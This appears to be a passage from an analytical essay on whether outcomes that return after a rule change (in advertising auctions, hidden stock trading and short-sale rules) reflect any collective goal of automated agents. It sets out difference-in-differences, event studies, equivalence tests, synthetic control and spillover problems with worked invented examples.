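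Entry may have affected the Toronto market too. Malinova and Park note that high-frequency trading, in which programs post and cancel offers within fractions of a second, was still at an early stage there in 2005. They interpret the rise in makers' revenue as support for the view that rebates attracted such firms, and they expect that the resulting competition later reduced makers' revenue. Their data stop in November 2005, so this second return is a conjecture, but it is plausible because rebates can be an important source of income for these firms. Foucault cites an estimate that rebates made up about 15% of what one high-frequency firm earned per trade in Dutch shares.

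Selection of this kind is easy to mistake for foresight. After a few years, a market may contain only firms whose habits suit the new rule, and an observer who arrives late could think the firms chose those habits to suit it.

### A price held between opposed goals

Sometimes an outcome stays stable because people are pulling it in opposite directions. When a policy weakens one side, that side looks for other ways to pull, and the outcome drifts back. The systems scientists Donella Meadows and John Sterman describe this pattern as *policy resistance*.

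A simple model makes the point clearer. Publishers want $H$ for a thousand views and advertisers want to pay $L$. Each side pushes the price towards its own target, harder the further away the price is, and the two sides have strengths $a$ and $b$. The pushes balance at

$$p = \frac{aH + bL}{a + b}$$

If publishers want $6, advertisers want $2 and the two are equally strong, the price settles at $4. A rule that halves the publishers' strength lowers it to about $3.33. If the publishers then find another tool that restores their strength, the price returns to $4, even though neither side ever wanted that price.

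The history that Goke and colleagues give of advertising auctions fits this description fairly well. Publishers noticed that the top bid was often far above the second-highest, sometimes by as much as 70%, and under the second-price rule the winning advertisers kept that difference. So publishers and exchanges introduced minimum prices, some of which software adjusted in real time. Advertisers complained that these minimums crept up to just below the top bid, and some suspected that sellers set them after seeing the bids. First-price auctions appeared to settle the complaint while giving publishers the difference openly. After the switch, advertisers began to shade. (Nobody seems to have measured how hard each side was pulling, so this is an interpretation of the history and not a tested result.)

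### Owners who rewrite their programs

A network of programs may also recover because people step in. Some advertisers on Xandr used the exchange's own bidding program, and Xandr also coordinated the switch to first-price auctions, so its engineers were in a good position to prepare.

After the September 2017 switch, advertisers who used Xandr's program paid 39% more the next day, but within a week the increase was no longer statistically significant. All other bidders together paid 84% more, and their increase lasted the full 60 days the researchers plotted. Goke and colleagues attribute the difference to shading built into Xandr's program. The comparison came out the same way in two of the other three batches. In the April 2020 batch, the increase was larger for Xandr's program (68%) than for the rest (41%). But Xandr's program accounted for only 5% of revenue there and cut its purchases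 by 80% after the switch. The researchers suspect it shaded so heavily that it won only the views its advertisers valued most.

Daily prices cannot show whether the programs adjusted their own bids or engineers adjusted them, since either could produce the gradual decline in the middle batches. Engineers had the information they needed to make the adjustment, because the exchange labelled every auction with its type and publishers told the bidding companies about the switch in advance. If the return took a team of engineers three weeks of work, it is evidence about how engineers respond to a rule change, not about what the programs do on their own.

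### Elster's demand for a mechanism

The long list of rivals makes the old dispute about functional explanation more important. The social theorist Jon Elster objected to the way Marxist writers explained government policies by their benefits to capitalism. According to the seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, he complained that these writers could always find a benefit, so no policy could count against their theory. If a policy raised the profits of individual capitalists, that was the benefit. If it reduced them, the writers could say it restrained greedy individuals for the good of their class. If it hurt the class too, they could say it made the system look legitimate.

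Claims about a network's goal can go wrong in the same way. Someone can say that the network wanted its margin back if the margin returns, or that it is sacrificing margin now to keep out competitors if the margin stays low. Elster's remedy was to require a demonstrated *feedback mechanism*, a process by which the effect sustains its cause. He accepted functional explanations of competition between firms, where survival in the market provides the feedback, but thought most others lacked such a process.

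The notes use breakfast to show what is missing. Even if eating breakfast helps children do better at school, that doesn't explain why they eat it, unless doing well at school somehow leads them to keep eating it. In the charger market, the analyst must show both that weeks of low prices raise the margin and that the higher margin keeps those weeks going, perhaps because owners drop any program that earns less.

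The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, replied that a functional explanation of why something exists can be correct before anybody knows how it came to exist. It may be true that giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed, even if we can't say how that advantage produced the necks. Cohen proposed testing such a claim against parallel cases, including ones that don't fit. For networks, this would mean checking many markets with similar bans to see whether new routes survive where they restore the margin and disappear where they don't. A student in the notes objects that anyone doing such a survey could easily mistake a coincidental correlation for an explanation.

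Cohen is probably right that good evidence can come before a known mechanism, but his reply doesn't help much with inferring a collective goal. Natural selection among firms and a deliberate plan could both make his "why" true, and only the mechanism distinguishes them, so Elster's demand for a mechanism is the better standard for that inference.

Finding the mechanism also shows which outcome the feedback acts on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* discusses an objection from Ruth Millikan, who pointed out that hearts make a thumping noise as well as pump blood. If a surgeon restarts a heart, the thump comes back, but nothing in the body regulates it. Publishers' revenue in the advertising auctions was a similar by-product. It came back down because bidders were reducing their own costs, and no bidder was trying to restore it.

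### Where each mechanism breaks the inference

Inferring a collective goal from an outcome's return takes six steps. Each rival mechanism is compatible with the first two but makes one of the other four fail.

| Mechanism | Step that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5: the system has the outcome as its goal | Makers stop adjusting at the old net price because competition leaves no further gain |
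| Separate learning | 6: the goal belongs to the network | Each bidder is trying to pay less for its own advertising |
| Market structure | 3: something pushes the outcome back | Random traders do not respond to the outcome |
| Entry and exit | 5: the system has the outcome as its goal | Closures stop when the survivors cover their costs, whatever anybody intended |
| Opposed goals | 5: the system has the outcome as its goal | The price settles at a level that neither side wants |
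| Reprogramming | 3: something in the network pushes the outcome back | People outside the network of programs do it |

Elster's objection applies to step 4, the claim that the outcome helps explain which routes the network uses. That claim is unproven until someone shows that the outcome feeds back into which routes are used, and it is false if the outcome is a by-product. Which step fails can therefore depend on how an analyst defines the outcome. In the advertising auctions, the inference fails at step 4 if the outcome is publishers' revenue. If the outcome is the bidders' discount, steps 3 to 5 could hold for each bidder separately, and the inference fails at step 6.

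The entry for reprogramming depends on whether the analyst counts the programs' owners as part of the network. If the owners count, something in the network does push the outcome back, and the analyst goes on to step 6. Owners who each rewrite a program for their own profit have only separate goals. If they had agreed to restore the old price, step 6 would also hold, and the collective goal would belong to a cartel of people.

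## How is a return measured with difference-in-differences?

Before asking why an outcome returned, an analyst has to work out how much of it had come back by a given date, and by which route. In an invented stock market, trading programs can send an order to an open exchange, where everybody sees the offers, or to one of several hidden venues, which don't show offers to anyone. The outcome is the percentage of all trading that takes place in hidden venues. A regulator then bans trading in the shares of 100 companies at one kind of hidden venue, with a few exemptions. Another 100 similar companies stay under the old rules, and their trading doesn't change.

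| Trading in the 100 affected companies | Before the rule | Twelve weeks after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked hidden venues | 8% | 1% | −7 |
| Other hidden venues | 12% | 17% | +5 |
| Open exchanges | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| All hidden trading | 20% | 18% | −2 |

### Two groups and two periods

Let $Y_{i,t}$ be the hidden share of trading in company $i$ in period $t$, where period 1 comes before the rule and period 2 after it. $D_i$ is 1 if the rule covers the company and 0 if it does not. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write $Y_{i,2}(1)$ for the company's outcome with the rule and $Y_{i,2}(0)$ for its outcome without it. The effect they want to estimate is

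$$\tau = E[\,Y_{i,2}(1) - Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i = 1\,]$$

where $E[\,\cdot \mid D_i = 1]$ means the average over companies the rule covers. Nobody can observe $Y_{i,2}(0)$ for those companies, because the rule did apply to them. The estimate uses four averages that anybody can observe:

$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y_{1,2} - \bar Y_{1,1}) - (\bar Y_{0,2} - \bar Y_{0,1})$$

Here $\bar Y_{d,t}$ is the average in period $t$ among companies with $D_i = d$. For all hidden trading, the estimate is (18 − 20) − 0 = −2 points.

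As with the charger ban, the estimate equals the true effect on average if companies did not react early and if both groups would have changed equally without the rule. The exact statement of that second assumption, parallel trends, is

$$E[\,Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 1\,] = E[\,Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 0\,]$$

An analyst can then get the missing figure by adding the comparison group's change to the affected group's old level. In the example, this gives 20% + 0 = 20%.

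Baker and colleagues point out that parallel trends in one unit of measurement need not hold in another. If hidden trading in the comparison group had risen from 10% to 11%, parallel trends in percentage points would take the affected group from 20% to 21% without the rule. Parallel trends in logarithms, which assume equal percentage growth, would take it to 22%. An analyst has to choose between these and give a reason.

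The result also depends on how companies are weighted. Counting every company equally measures the average effect across companies, while weighting them by how much they trade measures the average effect across trading. In their Medicaid example, Baker and colleagues estimate that the 2014 expansion raised deaths by 0.1 per 100,000 adults when they count every county equally, but lowered them by 2.6 per 100,000 when they weight counties by population.

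### One estimate for every week

A return takes time, so two periods are too few to show it. An *event study* repeats the comparison for each period before and after the rule. In a form close to the one Roth and colleagues give, the equation is

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \sum_{r \neq 0} \beta_r \, D_i \, 1[R_t = r] + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

- $Y_{i,t}$ is again the hidden share for company $i$, now in week $t$.
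- $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each company, which absorbs lasting differences between companies.
- $\phi_t$ is a constant for each week, which absorbs anything that moves both groups equally.
- $R_t$ counts weeks relative to the rule, so that week 1 is the first under the rule and week 0 the last before it.
- $1[R_t = r]$ equals 1 in week $r$ and 0 in every other week.
- $\beta_r$ is the estimated effect in week $r$, compared with week 0.
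- $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

The sum leaves out week 0 because every other week is compared with it. With one starting date and complete data, each $\beta_r$ equals the result of the four-average formula with week 0 as "before" and week $r$ as "after".

Suppose the invented market behaves like this:

| Week | Blocked venues | Other hidden venues | Open exchanges | All hidden trading | $\beta_r$ for all hidden trading |
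|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 12% | 80% | 20% | (baseline) |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 12% | 87% | 13% | −7 |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 14% | −6 |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 85% | 15% | −5 |
| 5 | 1% | 15% | 84% | 16% | −4 |
| 6 | 1% | 16% | 83% | 17% | −3 |
| 7 to 12 | 1% | 17% | 82% | 18% | −2 |

At first, every order that loses its hidden venue goes to an open exchange. Over the next few weeks, owners connect their programs to other hidden venues, and most of the orders go there instead. A regression with a single "after the rule" coefficient would average all twelve weeks and give an effect of about −3.7 points, which isn't accurate for the first two weeks or the last two.

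The coefficients for weeks before the rule should be near zero, since the rule can't have had an effect yet. Miller calls them a type of placebo test in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*. Coefficients near zero don't prove parallel trends, because that assumption is about the weeks after the rule.

That assumption also becomes more demanding with time. Estimating the effect in week 12 requires that, without the rule, the two groups would have stayed parallel from week 0 to week 12. If they would instead have drifted apart by 0.1 points a week, the error is 0.1 points in week 1 and 1.2 points in week 12. Baker and colleagues conclude that estimating long-run effects takes stronger assumptions than estimating short-run ones. An analyst who reports a return therefore relies on the late estimate, which is usually weaker than the early one.

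An analyst with twelve weekly estimates has twelve chances to find a week in which the effect seems to have gone. Baker and colleagues recommend wider confidence bands that cover all twelve weeks at once. Choosing which weeks count as late before looking at the data also helps.

### Return share and diversion share

Two ratios summarise what happened. Both are working measures for studying returns, not standard output from statistical software. The first is the *return share*, the fraction of the initial effect that has disappeared by a stated later date:

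$$\text{return share} = 1 - \frac{\beta_{\text{late}}}{\beta_{\text{early}}}$$

If weeks 1 and 2 count as early and weeks 11 and 12 as late, the return share for hidden trading is 1 − (−2)/(−7) = 5/7, or about 71%. A value of 0 means the late effect is as large as the early one, and 1 means the effect has disappeared. A negative value means the effect has grown, and a value above 1 means the outcome has overshot its old level.

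The second is the *diversion share*, the fraction of the activity lost from the blocked route that appears on other routes to the same outcome:

$$\text{diversion share} = \frac{\text{gain on other routes}}{\text{loss on the blocked route}}$$

Each gain or loss is a difference-in-differences estimate, so the analyst runs the weekly regression once for each route. By week 12, the blocked venues have lost 7 points and the other hidden venues have gained 5, so the diversion share is 5/7. Open exchanges have gained the other 2 points, but they don't count because trading there isn't hidden. Counting them would always make the diversion share 100%, because shares of a total always add up to 100%.

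For the same reason, repeating the calculation with amounts is useful. Suppose total trading in the affected companies fell from 1,000 orders a day to 900, with the same percentages as before. The blocked venues then lost 71 orders (from 80 to 9), while the other hidden venues gained only 33 (from 120 to 153). The diversion share is 46%, because some of the lost orders were not placed on any other venue.

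The return share and the diversion share both came to 5/7 in this market, but only because nothing moved to other hidden venues in the first fortnight and the blocked venues stayed shut. Two other histories end with the same 18% of hidden trading:

| History | Blocked venues (weeks 0, 1, 12) | Other hidden venues (weeks 0, 1, 12) | All hidden trading (weeks 0, 1, 12) | Return share | Diversion share in week 12 |
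|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-emergence | 8%, 1%, 1% | 12%, 12%, 17% | 20%, 13%, 18% | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| Immediate substitution | 8%, 1%, 1% | 12%, 17%, 17% | 20%, 18%, 18% | 0 | 5/7 |
| Same-route recovery | 8%, 1%, 6% | 12%, 12%, 12% | 20%, 13%, 18% | 5/7 | 0 |

As in the charger market, the total alone cannot distinguish re-emergence from same-route recovery. An analyst who tracked only the blocked venues could not distinguish re-emergence from immediate substitution, and would probably call the rule a great success in both cases. Distinguishing all three requires weekly measurements of the total and of every route.

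### When the early effect is small

The return share is imprecise when its denominator, the early effect, is close to zero. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by 1 point in either direction. In the re-emergence history, the early effect then lies between −8 and −6 and the late effect between −3 and −1. The return share could be anything from 50% to 88%, which is a wide range but still means that at least half of the early effect has gone.

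In the immediate-substitution history, both effects lie between −3 and −1, so the return share could be anywhere from −200%, meaning that the effect tripled, to 67%. If the error were slightly larger, the early effect could be zero and the ratio would be undefined. A return share makes sense only if the outcome clearly fell at first, and even then the analyst should report both effects in points beside it.

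There is also a way to avoid the division. When the early effect is negative, saying that the return share is at least 80% is the same as saying

$$\beta_{\text{late}} - 0.2\,\beta_{\text{early}} \geq 0$$

The left side is a simple combination of two regression coefficients, so ordinary software can compute a confidence interval for it. In the main example, the left side is −2 + 1.4 = −0.6, so the point estimate falls short of an 80% return.

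### Why an insignificant effect isn't a full return

Suppose the trading data are noisy, and the late effect of −2 points has a standard error of 1.5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.9 to 0.9. The effect is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but this does not show that hidden trading has fully returned. The interval also includes −4.9, which would mean that 70% of the original effect remains.

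The Medicaid estimates have the same problem. The population-weighted effect in 2014 was −2.6 deaths per 100,000, and Baker and colleagues put the average over the six years from 2014 at −0.70. The interval around that average, −4.53 to 3.12, contains both zero and −2.6, so the data are compatible with an effect that disappeared or one that never changed.

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a full return. The analyst first fixes a margin $m$, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then tests two hypotheses:

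$$H_1: \beta_{\text{late}} \leq -m \qquad\qquad H_2: \beta_{\text{late}} \geq m$$

An equivalence test starts by assuming that an effect of at least the margin $m$ remains, either positive or negative. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5% level, we can conclude that the remaining effect is smaller than $m$. This happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. Poor data therefore make a return harder to claim, whereas they make it easier under the usual test, which starts by assuming no effect.

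*Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), an economics paper on how people value present and future money, combines the two tests and gets four possible verdicts. For the hidden-trading market, with a margin of 1 point, they look like this:

| Late effect (standard error) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 (0.4) | −2.8 to −1.2 | −2.7 to −1.3 | An effect remains, so any return is partial |
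| −0.5 (0.2) | −0.9 to −0.1 | −0.8 to −0.2 | An effect remains but is too small to matter |
| −0.2 (0.4) | −1.0 to 0.6 | −0.9 to 0.5 | Full return, within the margin |
| −2.0 (1.5) | −4.9 to 0.9 | −4.5 to 0.5 | Inconclusive |

The last two rows would both count as "no significant effect" in an ordinary test, and economists confuse the two fairly often. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, rechecked the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from top economics journals. Of those estimates, 36–63% failed even lenient equivalence tests.

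Whether an estimate counts as a full return depends on the margin. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a very small margin leaves the test with little power, while a very large one makes the conclusion meaningless. It also warns that nobody knows how much bias comes from setting the margin after seeing the data. With a margin of 5 points, even the noisy estimate in the last row would pass as a full return, so an analyst who sees the data first can nearly always find a margin that gives this result.

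In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, the researchers fixed a margin of 0.4 standard deviations before the run and required the stricter 95% interval to fit inside it. For another measurement, with its own margin, the interval was too wide, so they claimed neither an effect nor the absence of one.

If the margin is set as a fraction of the early effect, say one seventh, the test has to include the uncertainty in the estimate of that effect, as the combination of coefficients above does. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) similarly warns that margins in standardised units need their own test procedure.

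The same approach works for the weeks before the rule. In *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, Dette and Schumann (2023) ask whether we can show that any difference in trends was negligible, instead of whether we found one. They offer three versions of the test, which set a limit on the largest, average or root-mean-square difference.

### Synthetic control

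Sometimes a rule covers a whole country, and there is only one affected market to study. Its closest neighbour may be a poor match. *Synthetic control* builds a better one by mixing several. As *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) describes it, the analyst takes a weighted average of unaffected units, choosing the weights so that the mixture follows the affected unit closely before the rule. The estimated effect in week $t$ is

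$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{A,t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$$

where $Y_{A,t}$ is the outcome in the affected country, $Y_{j,t}$ is the outcome in comparison country $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the hidden-trading rule had covered every company in one country. Before the rule, hidden trading was 14% in one foreign market and 26% in another, so an equal mix of the two gives 20%, the same as the affected country. If the foreign markets are at 15% and 25% in week 12, the mix is still 20%. If the affected country is then at 18%, the effect is −2 points. A real application would match the affected country over many weeks before the rule rather than match a single level. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) recommends a reasonably large number of earlier periods and possible comparison units.

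That guide also recommends a *permutation* test. The analyst repeats the calculation for each comparison country as if it had passed the rule, then checks how unusual the real gap is compared with the others. With 19 comparison countries, the affected one can at best rank first out of 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%.

Difference-in-differences is better for the 100-company version, where each group has many members and the groups' levels can differ as long as their trends don't. Synthetic control is better with one or a few affected units, a long history and a varied set of comparisons. It can't match values outside the range of those comparisons. For example, if every foreign market had less than 20% hidden trading, no mixture of them would match an affected country with 20% or more. A close match before the rule also doesn't show which version of the method to use, and *Synthetic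 Control Misconceptions* lists the belief that it does as a common mistake.

Picking separate weights for the blocked venues, the other hidden venues and the open exchanges complicates the diversion share, because the three effects then come from different mixtures and need not add up. Using one set of weights for all the routes avoids this, but usually matches each one less closely.

### When a regulator lifts the rule

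A rule that ends gives an analyst a second experiment. Suppose that in week 13 the regulator lifts the ban for 50 of the 100 companies. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe such cases by the sequence of rules each unit has lived under. With one period before the ban, one during it and one after, the 50 released companies have the sequence (0,1,0) and the others have (0,1,1). The effect of lifting the ban is

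$$E[\,Y_{i,3}(0,1,0) - Y_{i,3}(0,1,1) \mid \text{released}\,]$$

The comparison group is now the 50 companies still under the ban. The parallel-trends assumption is therefore that the two halves would have moved together if the ban had stayed in place for both.

If the ban caused the shift to other hidden venues and nothing else keeps orders there, lifting it should undo the shift. In the released companies, the blocked venues' share should rise from 1% back to 8%, and the other hidden venues' share should fall from 17% to 12%. Coincidence might explain the shift in June, but it is unlikely to explain a reversal that occurs on the date the ban ends and only in the companies released from it. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence than the original change alone that a rule caused a new route to grow.

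If the other hidden venues stay at 17%, the result is harder to interpret. The rise may have been unrelated to the ban, or owners may have already paid to connect their programs and see no reason to disconnect them.

Economists call the second possibility *carryover*, and some methods for rules that switch on and off assume there is none. Baker and colleagues explain that under this assumption, past rules do not affect present outcomes. A ban would then have the same effect in week 12 whether it began that week or three months earlier. This is a bad assumption for studying re-emergence, because re-emergence consists of agents adapting over time to an unchanged rule.

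Other methods are more suitable. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) compares units that share the same recent history of rules and analyses each reversal as a separate event. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) lets past rules affect present outcomes. It compares a unit whose rule has changed with units that started under the same rule and are still under it.

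De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille applied their method to Favara and Imbs's study of American states that relaxed their banking rules in the 1990s, by different amounts and at different times. The earlier study had found that deregulation increased credit at first but the effect quickly vanished, which looks very much like a return. The new estimates showed very persistent effects on the growth of credit and house prices. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille traced the disagreement to the older regression, which weights the true effects so badly that its long-run coefficients can have the wrong sign even when the effect never changes.

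Their method needs some units whose rule has not changed yet. If the regulator lifts the ban for all 100 companies on the same day, no company is left as a comparison. The analyst can still look at the dates, or build a synthetic control from foreign markets where a similar ban is still in force, if there are any.

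## How can the measurement mislead?

A difference-in-differences estimate can fall and recover when nothing in the affected market has adapted, or stay flat while the original outcome is returning. Most of the errors that cause this have known remedies, but each remedy needs data or assumptions that a study of automated agents may lack.

### When the rule reaches the comparison group

The programs in a network often operate both where a rule applies and where it doesn't. In the invented stock market, suppose a ban lowers the hidden share of trading by 10 percentage points in the 100 affected companies. Some traders who want secrecy switch to the other 100 companies, where the hidden share rises by 4 points. This effect on the comparison group is a *spillover*. The analyst subtracts +4 from −10 and reports an effect of −14 percentage points.

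If those traders lose interest in the comparison companies over the year, the spillover falls to zero and the estimate shrinks to −10. The return share is then 29%, even though hidden trading in the affected companies hasn't changed since the first month. The table shows this case and three others.

| Case | Month 1: affected, comparison | Estimate | Month 12: affected, comparison | Estimate | Apparent return share |
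|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spillover | −10, +4 | −14 | −10, +4 | −14 | 0 |
| Fading spillover | −10, +4 | −14 | −10, 0 | −10 | 29% |
| Comparison group follows | −10, 0 | −10 | −10, −6 | −4 | 60% |
| Real return, hidden | −10, 0 | −10 | −4, +6 | −10 | 0 |

The comparison group might follow the affected group if owners gradually start using one version of a program for every company. A new type of venue might hide a real return to the earlier pattern if it wins back the lost orders and also attracts orders in the comparison companies.

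*Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) credits Butts with the general result that, if both groups would have moved in parallel without any rule, the estimate equals the total effect on the affected group minus the average spillover on the comparison group. Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, shows that the estimate at each date depends on how much the spillover has changed since the baseline. A spillover that existed before the rule and stays constant therefore does not bias the estimate.

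A claim about the whole network has to include the +4. If all 200 companies trade the same amount, hidden trading across the market fell by 3 points, not by 14 or 10.

### The American short-sale pilot

A short seller sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. On the New York Stock Exchange, the "uptick rule" used to stop short sellers from selling into a falling price. In May 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended the rule for 1,000 stocks, every third one in an index of 3,000 ranked by trading volume. It abolished the rule for every stock in July 2007.

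Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020), in *Potential pilot problems*, examined both changes using the exchange's own order records for the 20 trading days on either side of each. Their main measure was how aggressively short sellers traded. Patient short sellers act as makers and earn part of the spread, while aggressive ones act as takers and pay part of it. The figures below are in basis points, and a negative number means short sellers earned money on average.

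| Stocks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, rule suspended | −4.1 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| 2005, rule still in force | −4.3 | −5.9 | −1.6 |
| 2007, rule abolished | −5.9 | −2.1 | +3.8 |
| 2007, already exempt since 2005 | −3.1 | −2.0 | +1.1 |

In 2007, the ordinary estimate is 3.8 − 1.1 = 2.7 points, which understates the total change in the newly released stocks by 29%. In 2005, it is 1.9 + 1.6 = 3.5 points, nearly twice the total change in the released stocks. The same rule therefore produced opposite spillovers, depending on how many stocks the SEC released.

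Boehmer and colleagues think that short sellers moved from restricted stocks to exempt ones after the partial repeal in 2005. They suggest that full repeal in 2007 made it practical to short a whole list of stocks at once, such as all the members of an index, including those that had been exempt for two years. As this explanation predicts, short selling in the two groups moved together less closely after the partial repeal and more closely after the full one.

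A second measure was even more misleading, because an analyst who relied on it would have concluded that abolishing the rule did nothing. The fraction of short-sale orders priced to trade immediately rose by 4.4 percentage points in the newly released stocks in 2007 and by 4.0 points in the exempt ones. The 0.4-point difference isn't statistically significant.

The spillover estimates are only before-and-after comparisons. Once the rule affects the comparison group, nobody can tell how that group would have moved without it, and Boehmer and colleagues concede that the rule could have affected every group of American stocks. They chose a short window partly to avoid the turmoil among computer-driven funds in August 2007. When they adjusted for market conditions, the 2007 spillover shrank from 1.1 to 0.8 points.

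Such adjustments can also remove part of the real effect. One of the market conditions was the average trading cost across all stocks, which the repeal may have changed. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) warns that, in general, when units affect one another, a background variable measured after a rule change may respond to the change's effects on other units.

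### Methods that allow for spillovers

The simplest remedy is a comparison group too far away to be affected. In a study of American community health centres, Tagawa compared counties that had a centre with counties more than 75 miles from one. This works less well for software, because a trading program can trade every share on an exchange, and a market remote enough to be unaffected by the rule may be too different to make a good comparison.

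Many newer methods use an *exposure mapping*, a formula that summarises how much each unit is affected by the rule's application to others. For example, an analyst might call a company "exposed" if more than half of its traders also trade shares covered by the ban. The analyst can then compare companies covered by the ban with companies that are not covered but have the same exposure.

Unequal exposure between affected and comparison companies biases the estimate. Suppose exposure adds 4 points to a company's hidden share, and 80% of comparison companies are exposed but only 30% of affected ones. According to a formula that *Causal Identification under Interference* attributes to Xu, the error is the effect of exposure times the difference in exposure rates, or 4 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −2 points. If the ban's direct effect is −10 points, the analyst reports −12 points. Equal exposure would remove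 the error, but Lasso-Jaramillo (2026), in *Spillover Gridlock*, considers equal exposure unlikely outside experiments.

An exposure mapping can easily be wrong, because outsiders seldom know which programs react to which. Tagawa requires the analyst to fix it before looking at outcomes and notes that a wrong mapping changes which situations the study compares. Several recent methods relax this requirement at a price:

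- Sato and Sugasawa (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences under Local Dependence on Networks*, need no mapping, but they do need to observe the network and they assume that effects stay local.
- *Efficient difference-in-differences estimation under partial interference with incremental propensity score policies* (2026) also does without a mapping, on the assumption that units affect one another only within separate clusters.
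- Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Under Network Interference*, use neural networks to adjust for differences in units' positions in the network. They need a large network for this.
- Lasso-Jaramillo estimates an effect for each unit and looks for patterns of spillover afterwards. In simulations, the estimates were off by at most 0.25%, compared with up to 31.2% for a standard approach, but the method assumes parallel trends for every single unit.

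A study of returns needs estimates at several dates. *Dynamic Difference-in-Differences with Interference* (Xu, 2026) provides them, including when rules start at different times. When the pattern of spillovers is unknown, the analyst has to state the assumptions under which the estimate is meaningful. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) works through several sets of such assumptions, using Card and Krueger's comparison of New Jersey and Pennsylvania as an example.

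Boehmer and colleagues point out that spillovers are easiest to estimate when there are many separate groups and the fraction of units under the rule varies between them. Regulators could design rule changes this way, though this is rarely possible on stock exchanges, where everyone trades in one market. It might be possible on an online platform with many separate forums.

### Early reactions and unusual starting points

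An outcome can dip and then return after a rule change because people acted early in anticipation. If traders know that a ban begins on Monday, they may rush their largest hidden orders through the week before. Hidden trading is then unusually low in the first weeks of the ban because those orders are already complete, and it recovers when new ones arrive, even though nobody has found a new route for them.

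If traders react before a rule change takes effect, the remedy is a baseline from before the announcement. The SEC had published the start date of the 2005 pilot in advance, and the two groups of American stocks diverged one day before it, which makes little difference to a 20-day average. In 2007, though, most of the 20 "before" days came after the SEC announced the repeal on 13 June. Boehmer and colleagues found that behaviour changed close to the repeal date, which suggests that few traders reacted early. An earlier baseline is safer, but it requires the two groups to stay parallel for longer, and rumours may have started before any announcement.

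*Regression to the mean* can also distort the estimate when an extreme value triggers the rule. Suppose every company's hidden share is 8% in the long run, but in any month half are at 6% and half at 10% by chance. A regulator bans hidden trading in the companies that were at 10% last month. Even if everybody ignores the ban, both groups will average 8% next month. The affected group will have fallen by 2 points and the comparison group will have risen by 2, so the estimated effect will be −4 points.

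The same drift can look like adaptation when a rule takes effect after an unusually low value. If a marketplace bans price matching just after a price war has cut margins from 30% to 15%, margins will probably rise again whatever the sellers' programs do.

Choosing cases by their early results can make a lasting effect seem to fade. Suppose a ban lowers hidden trading by 5 points in each of 100 companies and the effect never changes, but random error in the early estimates has a standard deviation of 3 points. The 20 companies with the largest early falls will show an average fall of about 9 points. If the later errors are independent of the early ones, the same 20 companies will show an average fall of about 5 points at the later date, and nearly half the effect will seem to have gone.

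A long average from before the trigger is a better baseline than the month that caused it. An analyst can also compare companies just above the threshold with others just below it, since which side they fell on was probably luck. However, there may be few such companies, and the result may not hold for companies far from the threshold.

### Other rules, other agents and other routes

If an exchange cuts its fees on the day a ban begins, the estimate combines the effects of both changes. A later change can also be mistaken for a return. For example, if the remaining hidden venues halve their fees in week 6, orders will move there even if the ban had nothing to do with it. Comparing the dates of the changes helps to separate their effects, as does looking at companies affected by only one of them.

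Good design can also help separate the effects of rules introduced together. A later SEC pilot on minimum price steps for small companies had three test groups. The first had wider steps for quotes, the second had the same steps plus limits on trade prices, and the third added a restriction on off-exchange trading. Comparing each group with the one before it shows what each extra restriction adds to those already in place. Such groups rarely exist when a legislature passes several measures on the same day.

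The average can also change when sellers enter or leave the market. Suppose ten charger sellers earn a margin of 34% and ten earn 26%, for an average of 30%. A ban lowers every margin by 10 percentage points, so the average falls to 20%. Then the ten less profitable sellers close, and the average rises to 24% even though no surviving seller has changed its price. An analyst who tracks only the ten survivors sees their margin fall from 34% to 24% and stay there.

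Following only survivors can also mislead, because they may have adapted better than the sellers who left. Reporting both averages and the number of departures is sensible. In the 2007 short-sale study, only one of 360 exempt stocks and three of 728 newly released ones dropped out, so departures could hardly have affected the results. They matter more where an owner can close one account and open another the next day.

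People may also get around a rule in ways the data don't cover. When Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, shoppers could avoid the tax by buying them outside the city. *Estimation of Policy-Relevant Causal Effects in the Presence of Interference* (2023) therefore estimates a separate "bypass effect" for cross-border shopping. Counting only sales in the city would have made a move to stores outside it look like a fall in purchases. Similarly, Boehmer and colleagues' short-selling figures cover only the New York Stock Exchange, so they would miss short sales that moved to another exchange.

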